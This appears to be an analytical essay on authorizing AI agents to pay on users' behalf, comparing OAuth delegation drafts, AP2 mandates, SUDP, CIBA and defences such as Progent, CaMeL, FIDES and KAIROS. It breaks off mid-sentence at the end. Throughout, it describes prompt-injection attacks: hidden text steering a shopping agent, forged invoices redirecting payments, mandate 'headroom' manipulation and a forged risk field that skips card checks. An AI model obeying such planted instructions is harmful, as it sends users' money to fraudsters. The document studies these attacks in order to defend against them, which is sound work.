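At a meeting of the OAuth working group on June 1, 2026, George Fletcher reported that he had asked the AI model Claude to find drafts about agents and delegation. The search found 32 from the previous six months, more than he thought one person could read, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026).

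Several proposals address different parts of the same problem. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) would have all services represent the acting agent in the same way. *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026) would add a record of each delegation next to the `act` field, and Li (2026) would let a client create narrower tokens from the one it holds.

Jia and Peng (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows*, propose that an agent collect all the scopes it needs for a job and ask for them in one authorization request, so that it interrupts the user less often. This can be combined with attenuation, since the agent could later pass on narrower tokens. But attenuation only guarantees that no later agent gets more access than the first one had, so the larger the original request, the weaker the guarantee.

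| Draft | Date of revision | Expiry of that revision |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and Peng | February 2026 | August 14, 2026 |
| McGuinness | April 2026 | November 1, 2026 |
| *OAuth Delegation Chain* | June 2026 | December 8, 2026 |
| Niyikiza | June 2026 | December 17, 2026 |
| Li | July 2026 | January 7, 2027 |
| Sweeney | July 2026 | January 29, 2027 |
| Asor | September 2026 | March 7, 2027 |

The IETF's OAuth group received a new charter in June, and its work programme, *Web Authorization Protocol*, now includes authorization for automated agents that work for users across several organisations. The agent authentication draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which another working group adopted, leaves the details of delegation to OAuth, according to Sweeney. The drafts overlap, and Asor hopes to merge the approach with Niyikiza's.

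Some of the technical claims also need more testing. Niyikiza calls the rules for comparing limits new and reports that their formal verification is still in progress. If a mistake in those rules led a bank to wrongly judge one limit narrower than another, the bank would approve the widening that the system exists to prevent.

### What the limits leave open

#### Permitted actions in an unwanted sequence

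A limit on each payment doesn't limit how many payments an agent makes. With a maximum of €2,500 per payment and 12 approved suppliers, Ana's assistant could send €30,000 by paying each supplier once, and then do it again. Niyikiza acknowledges that the tokens in the draft don't restrict which permitted actions an agent chooses, their order or their number. A monthly spending limit would help, but the bank would have to track earlier payments.

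A spending limit is harder to enforce when an assistant splits work among several agents. Suppose Ana's token allows €10,000 a month, and the assistant gives each of four payment agents a token with the same limit. None of them has more authority than the assistant, so all four delegation chains are valid. If the bank counts each token separately, the agents could spend €40,000 a month. Asor's format doesn't limit how many agents can receive authority from the same token, so the bank would have to count all four agents' spending against Ana's original limit.

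Reading data raises a similar problem. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, argues that permitted facts, when combined, may reveal something the recipient has no right to know. One of Ana's agents might read her contracts with suppliers, while another reads her payments and a third writes to Orion Print. Each stays within its scope, but the resulting email could reveal what Delta Paper charges. Tallam stresses that this can happen without any prompt injection, when agents divide up a job in the ordinary way.

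#### Scopes that can't be divided

Attenuation can separate only the actions that a service's permissions distinguish. If Ana's bank offers `payments.create` and no finer limits, the three tokens in the chain all permit the same payments:

`S(3) = S(2) = S(1)`

This satisfies the rule, because every set is a subset of itself. Each agent could receive a token that expires sooner, but until then it could pay anyone. Sweeney wants each delegation to be strictly narrower than the last, but the delegation server can enforce such limits only on calls that pass through it. An agent with direct access to Ana's bank would still have whatever authority the bank's own token gave it.

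#### Services that ignore the actor

Ana's bank may also overlook the `act` field. Programs usually ignore token fields they don't recognise, so an old payment server might read only `sub` and `scope`. It would then treat the assistant's request as Ana's own, even though the login server had named both in the token. Her €2,500 limit for the assistant would have no effect if the bank kept it in a separate policy that depended on identifying the actor.

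McGuinness finds that many services infer the agent from the client identifier instead, although Ana's assistant may share that identifier with other customers' assistants. Even McGuinness's proposal only recommends checking the user and actor together, and each service still sets its own policy on which agents may act for which users. Two banks could therefore interpret the same token identically but make different decisions.

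#### Revocation that comes too late

Cancelling a token doesn't necessarily cancel the tokens issued from it. Under token exchange, the server creates a new token with no lasting link to the old one, so a bank that wants both to end together must link them itself. Creating a narrower token also leaves the original valid, so the bookkeeping agent can give the payment agent permission to pay only Delta Paper and still pay Orion Print itself.

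Lists of revoked tokens help, but the bank may be using an old copy. Short expiry times reduce the damage, though agents can do a lot in a short time:

`requests after revocation ≤ requests per second × seconds until expiry`

An agent that makes five requests a second could send 300 before a 60-second token expired. If the token allowed only 10 uses, the agent could make at most 10 requests, however fast it worked. Tallam reports that Parakhin has formally shown that limiting uses has this advantage over limiting time, and South also recommends limiting uses. But the services that accept the token would need to share a count, or the agent could make 10 requests at each of them.

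A token can also become outdated before anyone revokes it. Ibrahim and Li (2026) object in *Overlaying Governance* that a token's contents stay fixed after the server issues it, while the circumstances may change. If Ana starts a dispute with Delta Paper at 9:20, a payment token issued at 9:00 still works until 10:00. Ibrahim and Li would recheck the delegation at each action, using current information. That would stop the payment if Ana had recorded the dispute where the checking system could access it.

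### Authority to pay and the wish to pay

Suppose Ana's bank recognises every agent, enforces detailed limits and learns of revocations immediately. Delta Paper then sends an invoice like the one described earlier, charging €2,400 for goods worth €1,400. The assistant passes the invoice to the bookkeeping agent, which authorizes the payment agent to pay Delta Paper up to €2,400. All three tokens are valid, and the payment is within Ana's limits.

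The chain proves that Ana's authority reached the payment agent without any agent expanding it. Ana approved the limits before the invoice arrived, so the chain doesn't prove that she wanted this payment. The bank would receive an equally valid chain for an honest invoice of the same amount, so within the limits the likelihood ratio is still 1, as it was for an ordinary access token. Delegation helps by reducing the set of payments for which this is true.

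A better record of delegation may also affect who bears the loss. Under the doctrine of *apparent authority*, a person can be responsible for an agent's actions if an outsider reasonably believed that the person had authorized them. South and colleagues argue that verifiable delegation would let services confirm an agent's authority instead of relying on appearances, although courts have yet to settle how the law of human agents applies to AI. The tokens would help Ana if an agent exceeded her limits, because they would show that she never authorized it to do so. The bank could also use them as evidence that she authorized the payment to Delta Paper if she disputed it.

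## Can a signed approval show what the user wanted?

A delegation chain can show Ana's bank that the assistant stayed within her limits, but she set those limits before the invoice arrived. The bank could instead ask for evidence that she approved this payment. Several schemes provide this evidence as a *mandate*, a signed record of what a user has approved, such as an item, a payee and a maximum price.

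In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which is built around mandates. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026, and the FIDO Alliance's working groups are taking over standardization of the protocol. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* promises "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action", which is more than an access token provides. Whether AP2 delivers this depends on what Ana sees before anything is signed.

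### An AP2 purchase, step by step

AP2's first version supports payment cards, with bank transfers planned for later. So suppose Ana asks her assistant to order printer paper from Delta Paper's online shop and pay by card.

The purchase needs two mandates. The *Checkout Mandate* tells Delta Paper that the assistant may buy these goods on these terms. The *Payment Mandate* tells the companies handling the card payment that the assistant may pay for them. AP2's *Flow Examples* describes the process:

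1. The assistant fills a basket. Delta Paper returns a *checkout*, which lists the goods and the price and carries Delta Paper's signature.
2. The assistant asks Ana's *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet, which cards she can use, and picks one.
3. The assistant drafts both mandates and sends them to a *trusted surface*, an approval screen that no language model may operate.
4. Ana reads the terms and confirms them, for example with her fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs both mandates.
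5. The assistant sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The assistant sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to Delta Paper, which compares the mandate with its own checkout and starts the payment.
7. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The processor and Delta Paper then issue signed receipts.

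Both mandates contain the same hash of the signed checkout:

`checkout_hash = transaction_id = hash(signed checkout)`

If someone changes the price after Ana approves it, the hash no longer matches. The hash also stops the assistant from using her Payment Mandate to pay for a different basket. Under UCP, a shopping standard that works with AP2, the Checkout Mandate contains the whole checkout, including the shop's signature. The signature on the mandate therefore also covers the terms the shop signed.

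AP2 allows the trusted surface to sign with either Ana's own key or the assistant maker's key. If it signs with the maker's key, Delta Paper learns only that the maker vouches for Ana's approval.

#### When Ana is away

Ana may prefer to say "buy paper when the price drops" and leave. For this case, AP2 uses *open* mandates, in which she approves conditions rather than a finished basket. Each open mandate contains the assistant's public key so that no other agent can use it. AP2 recommends that these mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

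When the assistant finds a suitable offer, it writes *closed* mandates for that checkout and signs them with its own key. Delta Paper and the credential provider check the mandates against Ana's conditions. If either can't tell whether a condition is met, it can return an error that brings Ana back to approve the purchase herself.

This gives them much the same evidence as a delegation token, because Ana signed the conditions and the assistant chose the purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also forbids the assistant to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. But that rule relies on the shopping agent to comply, and the same document treats the agent as a potential attacker. A credential provider that wants to protect against double spending should therefore keep its own record of the mandates it has accepted.

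### Approving one exact operation

*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol for any action that requires a secret, such as a password or access token. A separate program, the *custodian*, stores Ana's bank token in encrypted form, and the assistant never holds it.

To make a payment, the assistant writes out the full operation, including the payee, amount and expiry time. The custodian adds a random number that it will accept only once. Ana's phone displays the operation, and if she approves, her passkey signs this value:

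`challenge = hash(label, random number, hash(operation))`

When Ana approves the payment with her passkey, the passkey also produces a key that unlocks the stored token. The custodian checks the signature, makes the payment and returns only the result to the assistant. If the assistant changes the account number after Ana approves, the signature check fails. An attacker who takes over the assistant can propose payments but can't steal a token to use later.

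In a test by Yu and colleagues, a call took 0.45 milliseconds with an ordinary token and 1.21 milliseconds with SUDP, not counting the time a person needs to read and approve the operation. Their security proof assumes that the operation includes every detail that affects the payment, that Ana's phone displays all those details accurately, and that the custodian carries out the operation exactly as described. They consider the agent's choice of which operations to propose a separate problem.

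SUDP works with services without changing them, so Ana could use it even if her bank offers only `payments.create`. But the bank would see an ordinary token and have no evidence of her approval. AP2 requires more companies to change their systems, but each of them can then check a mandate for itself.

### Approval on a separate device

A bank can also ask Ana directly. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, define a method known as CIBA, which separates the device that makes a request from the device on which the user approves it. A version for financial services from the OpenID Foundation gives the example of a customer who authorizes a payment at a shop till or fuel station. With an agent, the assistant's server takes the place of the till:

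1. The assistant sends the bank a request that identifies Ana and can include a short message for her.
2. The bank sends a prompt to the banking app on her phone.
3. Ana logs in to the app and approves or refuses.
4. If she approves, the assistant receives a token from the bank.

Ana still has to press the button on her phone, but hidden text in an invoice may influence the message she reads there, because the assistant supplies it. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity scheme, requires this message to include a readable statement of purpose when a company asks for someone's personal details. However, a deceived assistant could write a readable but false statement, such as "monthly paper order" for a payment to a fraudster.

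The bank should therefore build the screen from the payee and amount it will use for the payment. The assistant can supply both in a detailed authorization request. The bank should also limit the resulting token to that payment. Otherwise, Ana might approve €460 on her phone and give the assistant a token it can use to pay anyone.

### What Ana's signature blocks

Suppose Ana approves "pay Delta Paper up to €500" for an order that costs €460.

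| What goes wrong | Does her signed approval prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The assistant requests a payment to another account | Yes, if the approval includes Delta Paper's account number and the bank compares it |
| The assistant requests €700 | Yes |
| The assistant requests €500 instead of €460 | No, because €500 is within her maximum |
| The assistant uses the same approval twice | Only if the bank records that it has been used |
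| Delta Paper bills her for paper it never sent | No |
| The assistant presents a fraudster's account as Delta Paper's new one, and Ana believes it | No |

In the last case, the deception happens before Ana signs. Her signature then helps the fraudster, because it ensures that the bank pays exactly the account and amount the fraudster wanted her to approve.

How much a signed approval says about a payment depends on how well Ana tells honest requests from false ones:

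`likelihood ratio = P(Ana approves | genuine) / P(Ana approves | false)`

If a user approves 98% of genuine payment requests and 70% of false ones, her approval multiplies the odds that a payment is genuine by only 1.4. If the screen warned her that the account number was new, and she then approved only 10% of false requests but still 98% of genuine ones, her approval would multiply the odds by 9.8. Better cryptography would not change either figure, because it does not affect which requests she approves.

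### Attacks on the checks

A mandate blocks a substitution only if the receiving software makes the right checks. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) examines two checks that the first version of AP2 left to each company, whether a mandate has already been used and whether it is being used for its intended purpose. Agents often repeat a request when they get no answer, so a valid mandate can lead to two payments even without an attacker. Someone who finds a mandate in a log could also submit it again or use it for another purpose.

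The researchers, who work at eBay, simulated these attacks against four versions of a checking program. The first checked only the mandate's signature and expiry time. The second also rejected any mandate whose unique number had already been used. The third instead compared a hash of the task, agent, merchant and permitted action with the hash in the mandate, and the fourth checked both the unique number and the hash.

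| Checks in addition to signature and expiry | Same request repeated | Mandate used in another context |
|---|---|---|
| None | Missed | Missed |
| Single use | Blocked | Missed |
| Context | Missed | Blocked |
| Single use and context | Blocked | Blocked |

Neither check was enough alone, because a single-use mandate can still cause harm if it is used in the wrong place. With both checks, the program stopped every simulated attack and took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 requests a second.

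Lan and colleagues deliberately left the two checks out of the simplest version, so it was certain to fail. The experiment shows which check protects against which attack, but not how often real payment systems fail. They acknowledge that neither check helps when prompt injection leads an agent to obtain a valid mandate for the wrong purchase.

AP2 version 0.2 added defences against replay, but other gaps remain. In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), Jiang, Yu and colleagues modelled AP2 and three other protocols in Tamarin, a program that searches for sequences of messages that break a stated rule. They found 40 previously undocumented problems, 10 of them in AP2.

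The promise to block another payee can fail when a merchant's identifier is empty. AP2's software library normally compares merchants by identifier, but if one is empty, it compares their names and websites instead. When the researchers approved a merchant with an empty identifier and then presented a mandate for a different merchant with the same name and website, the library accepted it. In another test, the library skipped the comparison with the final checkout because the program calling it had not supplied the expected value.

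In x402, a protocol with more than 75 million reported transactions in a recent 30-day period, a payment request can contain one set of terms for software and another in readable text. The software tested could create a payment without checking that the two matched. In a test of another protocol, MPP, the payment succeeded but the delivery failed, and retrying made a second payment. Single-use checks don't prevent this, because the retry starts a new payment with its own credential.

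Jiang and colleagues stress that these problems are not proven weaknesses in live payment services, which may have further checks. The merchant test still gives Ana's bank a good reason to compare account numbers rather than names.

### Attacks before the signature

Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built a shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and the first version of AP2, then asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten ordinary trials, the agent never ranked an irrelevant product first. After they hid an instruction in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the request. The attack changed the agent's choice of product without tampering with AP2's signatures, and the mandates remained valid throughout.

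Ten out of ten is a small sample, compatible with a true rate as low as about 69%. The model is also older than the ones people use now, and a product at the top of a list has not yet been bought. A buyer who reads the approval screen might notice the wrong shoes, but Ana would have more trouble noticing a wrong account number because she has probably never memorised the right one.

An attacker can also target the conditions that the user approves. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, listed 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and built demonstrations of the eight most serious. In one, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50 and plans to be away during the purchase:

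1. An earlier software update has loosened the instructions of the sub-agent that compares mandates with the user's request. It now accepts deviations that seem justified.
2. A dishonest merchant's catalogue claims that the purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom" and that the payee will be settled at checkout.
3. The merchant's price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee. The agent copies this into the open mandate, which now has an $80 maximum and no restriction on who gets paid.
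4. The trusted surface shows both terms but presents them as headroom. The user sees no warning and approves.
5. The merchant charges $80 for the $50 camera, and the agent signs.

The screen hid nothing, and every signature is valid. Aviv and colleagues recommend that ordinary software compare the mandate with the user's original $50 limit and reject an $80 maximum. The screen should also show the exact maximum and make clear when any payee is allowed. These fixes are sensible, but the user has to enter the limit somewhere the merchant's text can't reach. The demonstration assumes the user approves, so it doesn't measure how many people would.

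Another demonstration involves the extra check that a bank may request for a risky card payment. In AP2's sample software, the shopping agent fills in an unsigned field with information about risk. A thief with a stolen card can run their own agent and write in that field that the cardholder has already passed the check. If the payment processor trusts the field, it won't request the check again, so the mandate system can remove the only check that would have reached the real cardholder.

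### Do people read what they approve?

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of permission prompts. That suggests a habit of saying yes, but it doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been fine. To measure whether users notice harmful requests, researchers have to plant some and count how many people refuse.

Older research suggests that many people ignore permission screens. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when they installed an Android app. Only 3% of those surveyed could correctly answer three questions about what the permissions meant.

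People do heed some warnings, however. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about a site's certificate, which were often false alarms, but users of both browsers clicked through fewer than a quarter of warnings about malware and phishing. The figures suggest that Ana would take a prompt more seriously if it were rare and usually right, but neither study involved agents or payments, so we can't use them to estimate how often she would catch a forged invoice.

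This is the main argument for keeping approval for unusual, high-stakes steps. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) propose letting an agent act alone within limits and asking a person only about a new payee, a changed destination, a higher value or an irreversible payment. The person then approves a hash of the exact transaction. The team works for ChainIT, which sells such a system, but people with no product to sell have proposed similar designs. In SUDP, one approval from the user can cover repeated low-risk actions, such as reading an inbox. Janus, described by Zhou and Zhang, applies the user's standing rules first. It sends only the calls that those rules don't approve to a permission assistant, which may consult the user.

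Suppose Ana uses the rule described earlier, under which only new accounts need her approval. If she receives 30 invoices a month and her suppliers make two bank changes a year in total, she would answer two prompts a year instead of 360. She would then have time to phone the supplier about each change, using a number she already has.

The drawback is that she no longer sees the other payments. Delta Paper could overcharge her by €40 on every order without triggering a prompt, and an attacker who learned the threshold could stay below it. Ana can limit the loss with her monthly cap and a weekly list of payments, but she would discover the overcharge only after paying it.

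### When a customer approves a fraud

Banks already deal with genuine customers who approve payments to criminals, which they call *authorised push payment fraud*. UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, put 2024 losses from this fraud at about £450 million. Requiring the victims' approval did not protect them, even though they made the payments themselves rather than through an agent.

Until October 2024, whether British victims of bank transfer fraud got their money back depended largely on their bank. Payment firms must now refund most victims of fraudulent domestic transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the refund equally, and the victim may have to bear the first £100. The rules cover individuals, very small businesses and small charities. A firm can refuse if the customer took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent, though it can't refuse a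 vulnerable customer for negligence.

Suppose Ana lived in Britain and approved a £2,400 transfer on her phone because her assistant had repeated a fraudster's false account details. She would have a good case for a refund. Under Britain's refund rules, she might bear £100 of the loss, and her bank and the fraudster's bank £1,150 each, while the assistant's maker would pay nothing. The banks therefore have a reason to improve their warnings and close fraudsters' accounts, but the maker has no direct reason to build an assistant that is harder to deceive.

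Her claim would be less certain if the assistant had paid while she was away, under conditions she had approved earlier. The rules were written for customers whom a fraudster had tricked, but in this case the fraudster would have tricked only the software. If Delta Paper itself overcharged her, she might have no claim, because the rules exclude ordinary disputes with a genuine supplier, and she would have to ask Delta Paper for a refund.

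AP2's mandates and receipts are meant to provide evidence for a dispute, but the specification leaves it to others to decide who pays. Like delegation tokens, these records would help Ana if the assistant had exceeded her conditions. If she had approved a false description, however, they would show her signature on the payment but not the email that misled the assistant, unless the maker had kept it.

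There is a good case for making the assistant's maker share the loss when its software passed on false account details as fact or dropped a limit that Ana had stated. The maker, unlike Ana, can inspect and repair the software. Making Ana bear some of the loss would be fairer if she had paid despite a clear warning from her bank that the account was new and belonged to someone else.

Makers could object that they would be paying for other people's crimes, and that small companies couldn't afford it. They might also respond by asking users to approve every payment, so that there was a customer's signed approval for each loss. Liability would therefore have to depend on both whether Ana pressed "yes" and whether the approval screen gave her a realistic chance to notice the fraud.

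## Can software check the action and its data instead of the origin?

Ana's bank can't use the token to distinguish a genuine invoice from a forged one, because her assistant sends the same token for both. But the payments go to different accounts, one belonging to Delta Paper and the other to a stranger. A program can detect this difference, which Ana might not notice, by comparing the account number on every invoice with the one in her records.

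Most of these checks run between the language model and its tools. The model can propose any payment, but a separate program either sends or blocks it. How much this protects Ana depends on what the program compares the payment with and who supplied the rules.

### Rules on tool calls

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that compares each tool call with a list of rules. A rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on the arguments. Ana's rules for payments might look like this:

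```
forbid pay_invoice when not (account in confirmed_accounts)
allow  pay_invoice when amount <= 2500
```

When the assistant proposes a call, Progent does the following:

1. It selects the rules for that tool.
2. It tries the "forbid" rules before the "allow" rules.
3. It applies the first rule whose conditions the arguments meet.
4. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

The first rule blocks the forged invoice because the account isn't on Ana's list. The second rule allows a payment of €2,400 to Delta Paper. A payment of €4,000 meets neither condition, so Progent blocks it by default. When Progent refuses a payment, its default response tells the model why and asks it to continue with the user's task, so one bad invoice needn't delay the others.

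No language model takes part in this decision, so hidden text can't override it. But the right rules depend on the task. The assistant needs `send_email` when Ana asks it to write to a supplier, but the tool only adds risk when she wants a summary of her mail. Few people would write new rules for every request, so Progent has a language model write a policy from the request and revise it as the agent gets more information.

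Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows the agent only to find that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. One of those emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider, which might deceive the model into proposing `send_email` too.

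Progent handles this with a *solver*, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the solver tests whether

`A(new policy) ⊆ A(old policy)`

If a new policy only removes permissions, Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, the policy needs approval. This is the rule of scope attenuation applied to one agent over time. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

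Researchers tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel, Slack and office work, with 97 ordinary tasks and several hundred cases in which an attacker plants instructions in the data. With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the researchers automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that, without an attack, the share of tasks completed fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. Under attack, it rose from 54.0% to 61.3%, probably because an agent that follows a planted instruction often abandons the user's task.

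GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones resist more attacks unaided. Progent still cut Claude Sonnet 4's attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. When a person reviewed each expansion, the rate with GPT-4o fell to zero, but Shi and colleagues assumed the reviewer would reject every malicious recipient, which Ana might not do.

Suppose Ana never wrote the "forbid" rule and just typed "deal with today's invoices". The assistant doesn't know any account numbers until it reads her mail. The model then proposes permission to pay the account on the forged invoice, just as it would for a genuine one. The solver correctly reports in both cases that this would expand the assistant's permissions, and Ana gets the same kind of prompt for each. Her list of confirmed accounts distinguishes the two. Progent lets users and companies set permanent rules of this kind, and a policy written by the model can't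 override a ban in those rules.

Some attacks need no extra permission. For example, hidden text might persuade an agent to book one suitable hotel instead of another. Shi and colleagues removed two such attacks from the benchmark because Progent isn't meant to stop them. Progent also doesn't check what the agent tells the user, so it wouldn't catch an assistant that described a reminder as a new bill.

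Progent can check only the calls that pass through it. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) points out that checks on declared tools miss the effects of a script that the agent writes and runs itself. A tool can also change what it does while its name and arguments stay the same, so the old rule would still allow the call. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside company.

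### Relevant to the task, or authorized by the user?

Software can also check whether an action helps with what the user requested. Task Shield, a 2025 system, does this for each step an agent takes. If Ana asked only for a list of unpaid invoices, this check could flag a payment as unnecessary, even with no attacker involved.

But paying a forged invoice is highly relevant to "deal with today's invoices". Zhou and Zhang therefore treat Task Shield as a test of relevance that doesn't grant authority. In their example, a user has told an agent to send a report to a partner company's contact. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, so sending her the report is within what the user permitted. The agent then retrieves a document containing an instruction to copy in Bob. That instruction also concerns the report, but following it would add a recipient nobody approved.

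Software can likewise use Ana's own records to determine which account belongs to Delta Paper. An email announcing a new account is a proposed change that only Ana can approve, no matter how relevant the email is to her bills.

Conseca, another 2025 system, derives limits from the user's task and from context that somebody has marked as trusted, so a stranger's email doesn't shape them. Shi and colleagues object that Conseca relies on a model to write the policy and has no exact check on the result. The criticism is fair, but it partly applies to Progent too, because the solver compares each new policy with the previous one and can't check whether the model understood Ana when it wrote the first.

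### CaMeL and the forged invoice

A rule about accounts works because Ana can list her suppliers, but she can't list every acceptable email or document in advance. *Information-flow control* tracks where data came from and restricts what it may influence or where it may go. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses this approach to defend against prompt injection.

CaMeL uses two language models. A planner sees the user's request and writes a program for the job. A "quarantined" model reads outside material, but it has no tools and can only return values for the program to use. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and attaches labels to each value, recording its sources and who may read it. For Ana's request, the planner might write:

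```python
for message in read_mail(date="today", subject="invoice"):
    bill = extract(message, ["account", "amount"])
    pay_invoice(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

The forged invoice would go through CaMeL like this:

1. The planner writes the program from Ana's words alone. It hasn't seen the invoice, so the hidden text can't change the plan.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and labels its contents untrusted.
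3. The quarantined model extracts the account number and the amount. The hidden text may affect what it returns, but both values stay untrusted.
4. The program reaches `pay_invoice`. Before running it, the interpreter calls a policy, which is an ordinary function that examines the call, its arguments and their labels.
5. The policy doesn't let an untrusted value choose the payee, so the interpreter refuses the payment.

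The planner would have written the same program for a genuine invoice, and the policy would have refused that payment too, because a real supplier's email is also outside material. To pay any bills at all, the program has to take the account from somewhere Ana trusts:

```python
    bill = extract(message, ["supplier", "amount"])
    pay_invoice(confirmed_accounts[bill.supplier], bill.amount)
```

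The account number now comes from Ana's records, but the amount still comes from the invoice, so it is untrusted. An example rule from Nikolaou and colleagues blocks any payment whose recipient or amount is untrusted. Ana would need a looser rule, perhaps one that accepts an untrusted amount up to €2,500.

The revised program has another gap. The invoice no longer supplies the account number, but the supplier's name on it still determines which of Ana's accounts the program looks up. A fraudster could put Orion Print's name on a bill and cause a payment to Orion Print that Ana doesn't owe. Security researchers call this an *implicit flow*, because the untrusted text affects the choice without supplying the value.

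CaMeL has a strict mode that also tracks implicit flows. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested it against attackers who manipulate the data an agent relies on. These attacks succeeded 23.1% of the time in CaMeL's normal mode and never in its strict mode. But for Ana, a policy that accounted for every implicit flow would also refuse the genuine invoices, since an invoice has to influence which supplier she pays. The same paper notes that complete policies are much harder to write in practice than in a test.

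A developer has to write CaMeL's policies and decide which sources to trust. Each policy checks one call at a time, so a long job may fail at its last step, after the agent has already spent time and money on the rest. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole program before it runs, looking for any path that would break a rule. If it finds one, it describes the path to the planner, which can try to repair the program. The extension simplifies loops during this check, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

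### How FIDES differs

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), gives the planner more freedom by letting it choose each step after seeing the results of the last, as an ordinary agent does. FIDES hides untrusted results by replacing them with names such as `#read_emails_0`, which the planner can pass to other tools without seeing the text behind them.

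FIDES tracks secrecy as well as trust. When it combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who may read both may read the result:

`readers(x and y together) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)`

If Ana and her accountant may read the payroll, and Ana and Delta Paper may read an order, only Ana may read a message that draws on both. A policy can then stop the assistant from emailing that message to Delta Paper.

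Sometimes the planner needs information from a hidden text before it can continue. It can read the text directly, but everything it does afterwards then counts as influenced by untrusted data. Or it can put a narrow question to an isolated model, such as whether an email contains a meeting request, and allow only "yes" or "no" as an answer. A one-word answer leaves no room for a planted instruction, but Zhou and Zhang warn that it can still decide something important. If the question is "May we release this draft?", an attacker only needs to cause a false "yes".

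In AgentDojo with GPT-4o, planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never against FIDES with its policies switched on. The table shows the percentage of tasks GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
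| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding untrusted text recovers many of the tasks that the policies would otherwise block, but not all. Many banking tasks remain blocked because they tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Once the agent has read the file, FIDES treats the agent's next step as untrusted and blocks the payment. Using o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised the share of travel tasks completed with FIDES from 41% to 68%.

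The perfect security score came from tests in which Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company facing unknown attackers can't label its data that way. The tested policies also didn't check tool arguments. If Ana asked FIDES to pay an invoice under those policies, the decision to pay would come from her, and the fraudster's account number could pass through as a hidden value. FIDES can require a trusted payee, but somebody has to write that rule for the payment tool.

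The labels can also bring back the original problem. Costa and colleagues mention that a developer might treat a sender's address as trusted if it passes DMARC. The fraudster in Ana's case owns a lookalike domain and passes DMARC, so this rule would label an address the fraudster chose as trusted. Ana's own list of accounts is a much safer source, as long as the assistant can't edit it.

### What later tests found

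*Where Agent Defenses Fail* gives CaMeL's headline result as solving 77% of AgentDojo tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) called its task performance comparable to an unprotected agent's. Later tests confirmed its security but found a much larger drop in task performance.

In October 2026, Hempel and colleagues compared several defences, including their own system, KAIROS. KAIROS runs outside the agent's environment, so it can also monitor what the agent's scripts do. It releases an action if the values that determine what the action does, such as a payee, match values from a trusted source. It holds an uncertain action while the agent carries on, and a second language model later decides whether to release it. Each cell shows the attack success rate, followed by the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

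| Defence | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3.6-35B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% / 82.7% | 28.3% / 87.0% | 32.3% / 29.8% |
| Progent | 11.5% / 78.2% | 5.4% / 82.1% | 8.0% / 31.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% / 38.0% | 0.4% / 40.4% | 0.0% / 26.5% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% / 85.1% | 1.3% / 84.6% | 2.4% / 32.3% |

In these runs, nobody was available to approve blocked actions, which hurts strict systems most. The researchers also had a reason to show KAIROS at its best. But *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result for CaMeL from a separate test, in which no attacks succeeded in 629 cases and CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. CaMeL also uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens as an ordinary agent.

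These figures allow a rough comparison with the token check, whose likelihood ratio was 1. Suppose a defence passes wanted actions in proportion to the tasks it preserves, and unwanted ones in proportion to the attacks that still succeed. For GPT-4.1 with Progent:

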